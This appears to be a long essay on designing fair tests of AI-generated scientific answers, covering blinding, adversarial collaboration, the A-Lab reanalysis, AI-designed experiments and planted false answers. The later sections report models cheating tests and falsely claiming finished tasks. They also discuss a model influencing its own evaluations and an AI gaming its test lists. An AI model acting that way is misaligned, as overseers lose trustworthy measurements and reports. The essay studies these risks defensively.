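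CACHE teams have more freedom than CASP teams because they choose the molecules on which the organisers judge them. The organisers of the third challenge asked for molecules unlike those already known to bind. Over 85% of the teams' choices were new in this sense, but 27 of the 28 confirmed hits had the same type of ring structure as known binders. Scoring only binding would have rewarded teams for small variations on published molecules, so three chemists on the committee also scored novelty. The one clearly new hit is still in doubt because the molecules chosen to follow it up were not closely related to it and none of them worked.

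The organisers also asked the teams to predict which of the 1,739 molecules would bind, so that everyone faced the same questions. The team that predicted best was not the one whose own list had produced the most hits.

### Blind analysis in physics

People who analyse physics data often have to study it to find faults in the instrument, so physicists hide only the final result from them, by adding a secret number, or *offset*, to it.

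Suppose a theory predicts a value of 7.0, the data give 7.3, and a computer adds a secret offset of 4.1, so the analysts see 11.4. They can still check whether the first and second halves of the data agree, or how much leaving out a faulty detector changes the result, because the offset cancels out of any difference. But they can't tell whether a change brings the result closer to 7.0. If they could, they might look for mistakes only until the result looked right. Once they have settled on a method, somebody reveals the offset, and they publish 7.3.

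Physicists at Fermilab used this method to measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The result depended on the rate of a clock. Two people outside the team set the clock slightly wrong and kept the true rate secret until the team had finished its first analysis in 2021.

Researchers looking for gravitational waves have also planted false signals. In September 2010, a few of them secretly added one to the data from their detectors. The others found it and had drafted a paper about it by the time they learned in March 2011 that it was false. Unlike a planted false answer, a planted signal helps measure a procedure's power.

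A group could blind a coding agent in a similar way by shuffling the labels that show which participants received a treatment. The agent would write its analysis code using the shuffled data, and somebody else would run the finished code once with the real labels. The agent's choice of analysis could not depend on the real result, so the p-value would need no correction for that choice. However, the agent might miss a fault that affects only the treated participants.

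Coded labels would do little to keep test B blind, because an analyst who saw half the cultures die and half survive could guess which were which.

### What a blind test needs

This kind of test first requires unseen results, which can be hard to find. For example, laboratories released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Some results also arrive late or leak. In 2006, CASP cancelled four of its 102 solved targets because information came out early. In 2018, according to *Target highlights in CASP13*, it cancelled eight of 75 targets because information came out early or no structure arrived in time.

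Leaks are a bigger danger when the predictions come from an AI system that can search the web, since it might find a conference poster that a human competitor would miss. CASP asks laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints and conference materials until the predictions are in. A group testing an AI could also cut off its web access, or wait to run the experiment until the AI has submitted its predictions.

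The group and the AI's developers also have to agree on a score, and it helps to know the best achievable score. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* reports a blind challenge in genetics in which researchers used repeat measurements to estimate how closely any prediction could match the experiment. Without such an estimate, people may blame a predictor for laboratory errors. CASP's assessors have found some predicted structures accurate enough to help correct small mistakes in experimental ones.

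Finally, the test needs many comparable questions. Suppose a system that understands a subject gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, while one that guesses gets 50%. A single right answer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If passing requires at least nine right answers out of ten, the first system passes 74% of the time and the guesser 1.1%, a likelihood ratio of about 69. These figures assume the questions are independent. Ten questions about nearly identical proteins would provide little more evidence than one, which is why CASP asks for unrelated targets.

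Many scientific questions have no such set of comparable questions. The group in the enzyme example wants to know how one compound kills one bacterium. Being right on 60 of 200 blind questions about how other drugs work would justify the group's starting belief of 30% in the AI's answer, but would not test that answer.

A system can also make good predictions for bad reasons. One target in the 2024 round was a piece of a viral protein that the laboratory had shortened. Most models showed one end as a long spiral, as it would probably be in the full protein, but in the experiment that end had folded back on itself. Yuan and colleagues suspect that current programs are insensitive to such cuts. A program with this fault could still score very well on intact proteins, and CASP could expose it only because a laboratory happened to offer a shortened one.

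### A blind version of the enzyme test

The group could turn its one question into twelve by testing twelve strains of bacteria:

1. The AI gives its answer to someone who keeps it sealed. A designer at another laboratory receives the four explanations from the group's table without learning which one is the AI's.
2. The designer looks for an experiment that separates the explanations and makes twelve strains, each with a small change to E. In six of them, the change stops the compound from binding. In the other six, it makes no difference to binding. The designer confirms this in a test tube and seals the results.
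3. The AI receives the twelve DNA sequences and predicts, from its own answer, whether each strain will survive a fixed dose.
4. A technician who sees only code numbers adds the compound and counts the live bacteria.
5. Somebody opens the sealed records. The answer passes if at least eleven of the twelve predictions are right.

A system guessing at random would pass about 0.3% of the time. If the compound tears membranes, all twelve strains should die, and every prediction of survival will be wrong. The technician can't guess which cultures should survive, because all the strains have an altered E.

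The sealed binding results help explain a failed prediction. Suppose the survivors are exactly the six strains that the compound can't bind, but the AI named different ones. Then the AI probably misread the DNA, but it may still be right about the mechanism.

A designer who doesn't know the AI's answer can't concentrate on its weakest point. They have to distinguish between all four explanations, and may need further experiments, such as the dye test. Like test B, the blind version also can't distinguish the AI's answer from the unlisted possibility that E turns the compound into a poison.

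## Letting a sceptic design the test

The group in the enzyme example could also ask someone who knows the AI's answer and thinks it is wrong to design the test. A microbiologist who favours the membrane explanation will look for the experiment most likely to show that the AI is wrong. But the sceptic is also biased towards one result, and may choose a test that even a true answer would fail.

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together. Before anyone collects data, they write down which results would count against each side. A neutral arbiter often runs the study.

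### Kahneman, Hertwig and the Linda problem

The best-known early example is *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

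Kahneman thought people made this mistake because they compared Linda with their picture of a typical feminist bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the wording partly caused it, at least when people estimated numbers instead of probabilities. "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group, and some people might read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way.

They agreed to try a phrase that rules out this reading, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman predicted that people would still give it a higher number than "bank tellers", and Hertwig predicted that they wouldn't. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked different groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. After the first experiment, each man could propose one more:

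| Experiment | Proposed by | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and are active..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Students also estimate one other job | Both | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 2. No other questions | Hertwig | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| 3. Students rank and estimate five other categories too | Kahneman | 14.3 | 22.8 |

Experiment 1 supported Kahneman, although a similar story about a man called James produced no effect. Hertwig suspected that the extra question had caused the effect and removed it, and the effect disappeared. Kahneman added more questions, and the effect came back. Each man's experiment gave the result his theory predicted, even though a neutral person ran both. Someone who had seen only one of them would have missed how much the result depended on the extra questions, which nobody had expected to matter so much.

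The two men still disagreed at the end. Kahneman thought experiments 1 and 3 had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation, and Hertwig thought it was too early to say that. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes avoid the mistake. A 2021 replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, found the effect for Linda but not for James, and found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

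Mellers and colleagues also suggested rules for others who want to try this. Each side should say beforehand how it would interpret results it doesn't like, and the arbiter should keep a record. Both sides should expect the first study to be inconclusive. The arbiter should control the data and be free to publish with one side if the other pulls out. Mellers and colleagues called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already done something similar with two scientific opponents.

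### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to *integrated information theory* (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is based mainly at the back of the brain. According to *global neuronal workspace theory* (GNWT), people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a large part in this.

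Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed with a neutral group, the Cogitate Consortium, on the experiment, the predictions and the criteria for passing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

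The neutral researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with two kinds of scanner and, in 34 people with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull. At least two laboratories used each method. For the scanner data, the researchers tuned their analysis on a third of the participants and tested the predictions on the rest.

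| Question | IIT predicted | GNWT predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what someone sees? | Mainly at the back; the front adds nothing | At the front too | Type of picture: both places. Direction a face was turned: clear at the back, mostly absent at the front |
| What happens while the picture stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when it appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted. The front responded at the start but not at the end |
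| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | Neither pattern, on the measure agreed beforehand |

The missing response at the end was the biggest problem for GNWT. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain it, because the same method picked up responses at the end elsewhere in the brain and strong responses at the start in the prefrontal cortex. For IIT, the biggest problem was the lack of lasting synchrony. Its prediction about duration passed the agreed criteria, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen.

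IIT's supporters replied that the synchrony test had too little data. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the analysis had used a looser rule for choosing electrodes than the registered one, though Ferrante and colleagues report similar results with a stricter rule. They suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, GNWT's supporters have also published their own reading of the data. They could point to a second measure of connectivity, which showed brief links between the front and back of the brain, but nobody had chosen that measure in advance as the test.

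PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the wider debate as often acrimonious and 2023 as a low point. That year, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

The advance agreement settled what each theory had predicted, so GNWT's supporters can't deny that they expected a response at the end, and IIT's can't deny that lasting synchrony mattered to them. But it didn't settle how much data the synchrony test needed. The complaint about 12 electrodes is reasonable, but both sides could have set a minimum beforehand and agreed to call anything less inconclusive, just as the plan for the enzyme test treats a result as inconclusive when the controls fail.

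The experiment also did not settle how much a failed prediction should count against a theory. It tested claims about where and when activity occurs in the brain, and a theorist can give up such a claim and keep the theory's mathematical core, which is another instance of the Duhem problem. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and asked for a formal way to weigh results of different importance.

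Later projects have tried to fill some of these gaps. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, with supporters of both among the authors. Animal experiments allow denser recordings in the visual areas, which could answer the complaint about electrodes. Another collaboration, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026), registers every theory's predictions and will use a Bayesian method set out in advance to compare them. Its protocol also states that this experiment will reveal most about IIT, so readers know which theory the results could affect most.

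### The A-Lab's own definition of success

Sceptics examined the results of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, only after publication. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of 58 new materials that computers had predicted would be stable.

The A-Lab worked in a loop:

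1. AI models proposed a recipe, based on published ones.
2. Robots mixed and heated the powders.
3. A machine fired X-rays at the product. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how their atoms are arranged.
4. Software worked out from the peaks which materials were present and in what amounts.
5. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counted a success. Otherwise it tried another recipe, until it ran out.

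So the same system tried to make the material and judged whether it had succeeded. A wrong "yes" at step 5 would also stop the A-Lab from looking for a better recipe.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Of the 36 products that the original paper classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, they found at least one of these problems in 35:

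| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The predicted pattern fits the data very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit isn't the one originally predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The material was already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how atoms are arranged in a crystal. A computer might predict a material in which magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, regular positions. In many known materials, such atoms are mixed at random over the same positions, so the predicted material is new only if its atoms are actually ordered.

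For one target, Mg₃NiO₄, the ordered version should produce an extra peak at an angle of about 21 degrees, but the peak was missing. The paper instead fitted the data with a disordered structure and changed its success criterion so that this result still counted, although chemists have studied disordered mixtures of magnesium and nickel oxides for years.

Another target, a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, has almost identical X-ray patterns in its ordered and disordered versions. A match therefore gives almost no evidence of which one the A-Lab made, just as dead bacteria give almost none about enzyme E. The disordered version belongs to a family of yellow pigments that the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues could explain the whole pattern with known materials. They argue that anyone claiming a new material has to show why known ones don't explain the data equally well.

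Their reanalysis had limits. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they say that their own fits could be improved.

According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, defended the results with additional data on LinkedIn in December 2023. *Nature* later published an *Author Correction*, in which the A-Lab researchers said that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, "not necessarily new to science". They dropped one material that had been in the training data by mistake, and reanalysed the other 40 successes by hand, confirming 36 and calling four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the reanalysis. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel", and reports 36 successes out of 57.

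The two sides now contradict each other less than it seems from their numbers. The corrected paper counts a success if the A-Lab made either the ordered version of a target or a partly disordered one, so the A-Lab can have 36 successes and no new materials. The two sides still differ on how good some of the fits were. But the A-Lab became famous for its first claim, that it had made new materials, and its success criterion could not test that claim. A sceptical chemist asked beforehand might have added a rule that a product counts as new only if no mixture of known materials fits the data as well.

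Newer laboratories have added checks of this kind. *Dara* (2025) describes software that considers several explanations of an X-ray pattern instead of one. The laboratory in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) uses this software, and people there inspected every pattern again after the experiments had finished. An inspection that late can correct the published results, but it can't redirect a search that a wrong reading has already sent in the wrong direction. For *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes* (2026), a specialist checked every automated reading, including against other mixtures that might explain the pattern.

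### Google's chip layouts

A sceptic's test can also be open to challenge. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI method could arrange the large components of a computer chip in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human designers. They trained the method by reinforcement learning, first on other chips, and compared it mainly with human designers and an academic layout program.

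In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, compared the public version of Google's method with different baselines, including a commercial program and *simulated annealing*, a decades-old search technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the good ones. The commercial program and simulated annealing generally did better.

Google's developers objected that the critics had skipped the practice on other chips, used far less computing power, stopped training too early, and chosen outdated chip designs. The critics pointed out that Google had practised on confidential designs, so nobody outside the company could repeat that step exactly. The developers answered that the critics could have practised on other designs.

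This dispute resembles arguments about doses in drug trials. If practice matters as much as the developers say, the critics gave the method too little of it for a fair test. If the critics are right about simulated annealing, Google's first paper compared the method with weak baselines. More runs by either side alone won't settle the dispute, because the other side can object to the settings again. Both sides need to agree on the chips, the amount of practice, the computing budget and the baselines for a new run before seeing any results.

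### Tests that a true answer fails

In the enzyme example, suppose the sceptic keeps test B but raises the dose to fifty times what kills ordinary bacteria. The answer passes only if bacteria with altered E survive. At that dose the compound will probably hit other targets and kill the altered bacteria even if the AI is right. Say the answer passes 10% of the time if it is true and 2% if it is false.

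A pass would be good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 5. But the answer will almost certainly fail, and a failure has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.92

A failure on the sceptic's test should lower the group's belief only from 0.30 to 0.28. If the group treats it like a failure on the original test B, its belief will fall to 0.08, and it may drop a true answer. An uninformative failure can look more rigorous than an uninformative confirmation because the test was so hard to pass.

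The safeguard is for both sides to accept the test as diagnostic beforehand by writing down how likely they think a pass is. Someone defending the AI's answer would give the high-dose test a 10% chance of a pass and refuse it. For test B at the normal dose, the defender might say 80% and a sceptic who believes in the membrane explanation 3%. A pass would favour the AI's answer over the sceptic's by about 27 to 1, and a failure would favour the sceptic's by about 5 to 1, so neither side could easily dismiss the result as irrelevant afterwards.

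But a right to refuse tests gives some control over the design back to the side defending the answer. A defender, or the AI itself, could refuse every severe test until only the killing test was left. The arbiter should therefore accept a refusal only if the defender or AI explains why a true answer would fail the test, and should check that explanation on a case where the true answer is already known. For example, the antibiotic trimethoprim is known to kill bacteria by blocking an enzyme called DHFR, so bacteria with a resistant form of DHFR should survive a fair test. If the sceptic's test uses fifty times the usual lethal dose and kills those bacteria too, the dose is too high.

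*Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that each of the consciousness projects takes years, costs a great deal and covers only a few of the field's more than two dozen theories. It adds that theorists may revise their theories afterwards. A group with hundreds of AI answers can't negotiate a test for each one, but one agreement may cover many answers. For example, a single agreement about how to read X-ray patterns would have covered all 353 recipes the A-Lab tested.

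### Whether an AI can be the sceptic

An AI critic could propose a test for every answer in minutes. But most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about judging existing tests or reports, which is easier than inventing an experiment and persuading the other side that it is fair. POPPER's relevance checker, for example, reduced false positives by rejecting irrelevant tests. The AI auditor that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tried on finished projects caught most of the faulty ones when it had the logs and code, but it also flagged many sound ones.

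Training could make an AI critic unfair, just as it can make an answerer too easy on itself. A critic rewarded whenever an answer failed would do best by proposing tests that no answer could pass.

To avoid this, developers could try the critic's tests on answers they already know to be true or false, and score each test by

share of false answers that fail − share of true answers that fail

By the group's estimates, test B scores 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The killing test scores 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, and the high-dose test scores 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08. This rule gives low scores both to tests that are too hard and to tests that are too easy.

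The critic also has to know about explanations that the answerer missed, which is less likely if both learned from the same sources. The A-Lab's predictions came from databases that list only ordered structures. An AI critic trained on the same databases could have checked every peak without considering whether the atoms were mixed. A chemist quoted by Chemistry World said that until AI systems learn to handle such mixing, a knowledgeable person has to work out what the laboratory made.

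## Testing when people need the AI's help to design the test

Sometimes the system that gave the answer is better at designing experiments than anyone who could check the answer. If a group refuses the system's help, the test will be independent but may be poorly designed.

### How much the help is worth

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models and human experts choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model or expert described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent ran it on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reported the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time.

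At least two of the 24 experts worked on each problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 was compared with the best expert attempt. It was 2.3 times as efficient, with a wide margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3 times, it would typically need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including pay.

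All eight problems came with a clear measure of success, but a system testing its own answer may have to invent one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four problems without the scoring rule. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, either fall could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts knew the scoring rule.

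In almost all of these runs, the models built their own tests. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data for this, and its scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test contained.

The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A group that uses an AI's experimental design should therefore at least insist on repeats.

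### Why reviewers may miss the errors

People could let the AI design the test and then review the design. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that such review is enough for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. They imagine AI agents doing the research that decides whether the next, more capable model is safe to release. They also assume that none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Their argument runs as follows:

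1. Some research judgements have no clear criteria, and people get them wrong in systematic ways. One is deciding how much a test on a small, harmless model says about a powerful one. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a mistake.
2. Research that depends on these judgements will contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI agents do it.
3. Errors by AI agents will be harder to notice. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the others, and some of the agents' mistakes will be unlike any that people make. Agents with the same training will also tend to make the same mistakes, in more papers than anyone can read closely.
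4. Most sciences correct such errors through later experiments. But if the error is a verdict that a dangerous model is safe, the developer may release the model before anyone finds it.

They conclude that the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

Training an AI can change how many flaws reviewers catch in its test designs. In a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers check 100 designs. Twenty have an obvious flaw, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and five have a subtle flaw, which they catch 10% of the time. On average, reviewers catch 18.5 flaws and miss 6.5. Developers then train the AI to avoid whatever reviewers reject. In another 100 designs, there are only two obvious flaws but still five subtle ones, so reviewers catch an average of 2.3 flaws and miss 4.7.

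The designs are better than before, but the number of flawed designs that pass review has fallen by less than a third. A manager who counts the rejected designs will think flaws have become eight times rarer. The number of flawed designs that pass could even rise if a subtle flaw makes a design more attractive to reviewers, for example by producing cleaner results.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about agents that choose their own measures of success. At present, people usually choose the measure and agents try to improve the score, as in Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers. If an agent chooses a flawed measure, every later project that uses it will have the same flaw.

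The evidence for the argument is still thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks 29% of the time. These figures are evidence that models misreport their work under pressure, but not that the errors escape review, since the developers caught and counted them. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

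### A more hopeful view of experiments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith is more optimistic about work that experiments can check. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a score improved. In "normal science", such as biology, they ask whether an experiment was sound and what else its explanation predicts. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy, they can only think and argue.

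People have a good record of evaluating normal science, and Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science. If AI systems could do that part as well as top human experts, they could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check the rest of alignment research. Companies also want to automate biology and other sciences, so they have a commercial reason to solve the same evaluation problems.

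Carlsmith thinks it is harder for people to review an AI's work than a colleague's. A researcher usually has good evidence that a colleague is trying to get things right, but may lack this evidence about an AI. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

The two sides agree about much of the difficulty but differ on how much judgement remains in work that looks like ordinary experiment. Carlsmith compares such work to biology, where people manage well. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that even an automated search for bad behaviour involves choosing which behaviour to look for, building a realistic situation and interpreting what the model did. They think errors in those choices can remain however many times the search is run.

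Carlsmith's view seems right for the enzyme example, because other laboratories can grow bacteria with altered E, and a drug developer who relies on a wrong mechanism will probably find out. Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger case when the answer is "this model would behave well even if it could seize power", because nobody can safely test that by giving the model the chance to seize power.

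### Models that helped to evaluate themselves

AI companies already rely on models for part of this work. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this access to influence the measurements. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

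Anthropic argued that the risk was not significant because its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular if the search for evidence relied at all on code or analysis that the model had worked on. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the card, says that Anthropic admitted this circularity but did not resolve it.

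Both reasons also concern only the model's goals, but an honest mistake could distort the results too. Suppose a script crashes on very long transcripts, and the model fixes it by skipping them. If bad behaviour is most common in long transcripts, the measured rate will fall. To catch such errors, a company could keep a set of human-labelled transcripts and rerun the scoring software on them after every change.

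Outside evaluators can help by collecting evidence that the model hasn't touched. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it used Anthropic's documents along with its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete and early results from its unreleased evaluations. The independent evidence mattered because Anthropic argued, in part, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. But outside checks need time. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary, objects that outside testers got only days and that most of the card was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

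Later documents still give models a part in the process. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's own risk assessment. Such a review can be useful when it finds a mistake that people can confirm. Approval is much weaker evidence, because a model that had hidden goals or shared the assessment's errors would also approve. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cited the August report for its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. An error in the report could therefore affect decisions about later models.

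Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on evaluations someone built. The claim is only as good as those evaluations, so it matters how much of the work of building them the company leaves to its models.

### Ways of dividing the work

A group that needs the AI's help doesn't have to give it every decision. It could divide the work in several ways:

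| Arrangement | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI proposes many tests and a lottery picks one | The AI picking a test that it expects to pass | Every test on the list is weak |
| The AI proposes many tests and people pick one | Tests with flaws that people can recognise | People pick a weak test that looks strong |
| A different system designs the test without seeing the answer | A test tailored to the answer | The two systems share a mistake |
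| The AI designs the experiment and people set the success criterion | A criterion so loose that almost anything passes | The experiment can't separate the answer from its rivals |
| The group uses an AI without goals of its own | Deliberate deception | The AI overlooks the true explanation |

A group that needs an AI's help to design a test can ask it for a list of tests and draw from the list at random. Suppose the AI lists 20 tests that all look reasonable, and its false answer would pass four of them. If the AI picks the test, it can choose one of those four and pass every time. If the group draws one test at random, the false answer has a 20% chance of passing. If the group draws three different tests and requires the answer to pass all of them, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

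An AI that expects tests to be drawn at random from its list can fill the list with tests that its false answer would pass. The group could have other people or systems write half the list. If the false answer would pass all ten of the AI's tests but only two of the other ten, it has a 60% chance of passing one randomly drawn test and a 19% chance of passing three different ones. This is much better than letting the AI choose the tests, but it only works if outsiders can write some good ones.

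**Choice by people.** People may recognise a good test that they couldn't have invented, but experienced researchers often disagree about which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of safety research proposals, written with help from Claude Opus 4.6, and records which proposal researchers chose from each pair. Anthropic selected pairs on which researchers tended to agree, but still estimates that another researcher would agree with the recorded choice only 77% of the time.

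Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that people choose well. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences, not how the experiments turned out. If developers also train the AI on people's choices, it will learn to write proposals that people like, and people may like a proposal despite a subtle flaw. A lottery gives the AI less reason to make one proposal look better than the rest.

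People may be more useful for choosing the question than for designing the test. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The comparison involves only one scientist in one field. In the enzyme example, a person could ask, "Does the killing depend on the compound binding E?" and let the AI work out how to grow the bacteria. That question would have ruled out the killing test from the start.

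**A separate designer.** Splitting the work between two AI agents doesn't have to make the research worse. Jaffe and Sherburn compared one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 working alone with two copies, one that chose the experiments and one that ran and scored them. The single agent and the pair were almost equally efficient, at 0.80 and 0.84 times the experts' efficiency. The pair cost about $190 per attempt, compared with $101 for the single agent. The single agent was slightly more likely to act on random changes in its score.

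But both copies were the same model, so they would probably misunderstand the same things. The group needs a designer with different training to reduce shared mistakes, though the evidence from software shows that even models from different developers can fail in the same cases.

People can't fix a bad experiment by setting a strict success criterion. The killing test would pass a wrong answer even if they required that 99% of the bacteria die in every culture.

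People also have to keep to the criterion they set. Before testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out one dangerous ability, fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic reports that the model roughly reached those scores. The company then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with powerful enough ones.

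That decision was defensible, because the benchmarks covered short tasks and the job requires long ones. But crossing the threshold led to a less precise test instead of a "no". A group should decide beforehand what it will do if the result crosses its threshold, including who will judge and on what evidence.

Bengio and colleagues want to train a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and explains observations rather than trying to please people. It might also avoid the pressure that removes only the errors reviewers notice. Carlsmith suggests a more modest version, in which AI systems do limited tasks with short-term goals and so have less reason to plan a long deception.

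But Bowkis and colleagues already assume in their argument that the AI isn't deceiving anyone, and an AI without goals can still leave an explanation off its list.

### Planted false answers

A group that can't judge an AI's test designs can still plant false answers among the real ones and count how many pass. Anthropic's researchers planted saboteurs in an audit in much the same way. The share that passes estimates the false positive rate of the whole procedure, provided the same AI designs the tests and the same people approve them. Nobody who designs, runs or judges the tests should know which answers are planted.

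In the enzyme example, the group could use antibiotics whose mechanisms are well known. Polymyxin B kills bacteria by damaging their membranes, so the group could plant the false answer "this compound blocks an enzyme". If the AI proposes the killing test, the planted answer passes. The group would need to replace the drug's name with a code number, because the AI would recognise the name and know that the answer was false.

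A microbiologist who knows how the planted drugs work can often predict what a proposed experiment would show, so the laboratory may have to run only the experiments whose results are uncertain, which can reduce the cost.

Suppose the group plants 30 false answers and none passes. The true false positive rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the plants are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is

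(1 − *p*)³⁰

At a rate of 10%, that chance is only about 4%, so a procedure that bad would probably have let at least one through. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which says that if none of *n* cases goes wrong, the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it's accurate unless *n* is small.

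| Planted answers, none of which passes | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The group would need about 60 plants with no passes to confirm the 5% rate it assumed for test B. If one of 30 plants passes, the upper limit rises from 9.5% to about 15%. The group must not drop that plant as a fluke or keep adding plants until the figures look better.

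The group should also include answers that it knows to be true, because a procedure that rejects everything would reject every planted false answer. If 80% of the true answers pass and no more than 10% of the false ones do, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 8, which would raise a 30% belief in a new answer to at least 77%.

### Making the plants resemble real errors

The calculation applies to new answers only if the planted errors are like the ones the AI really makes. Suppose 80% of its false answers contain plain mistakes, which pass 2% of the time, and 20% contain subtle ones, which pass 60% of the time. The overall false positive rate is

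0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 13.6%

If all 30 plants contain plain mistakes, there is about a 55% chance that none will pass. The group would then report a rate below 10% when the real rate is nearly 14%. More plants of the same type would make the group more confident in the wrong figure.

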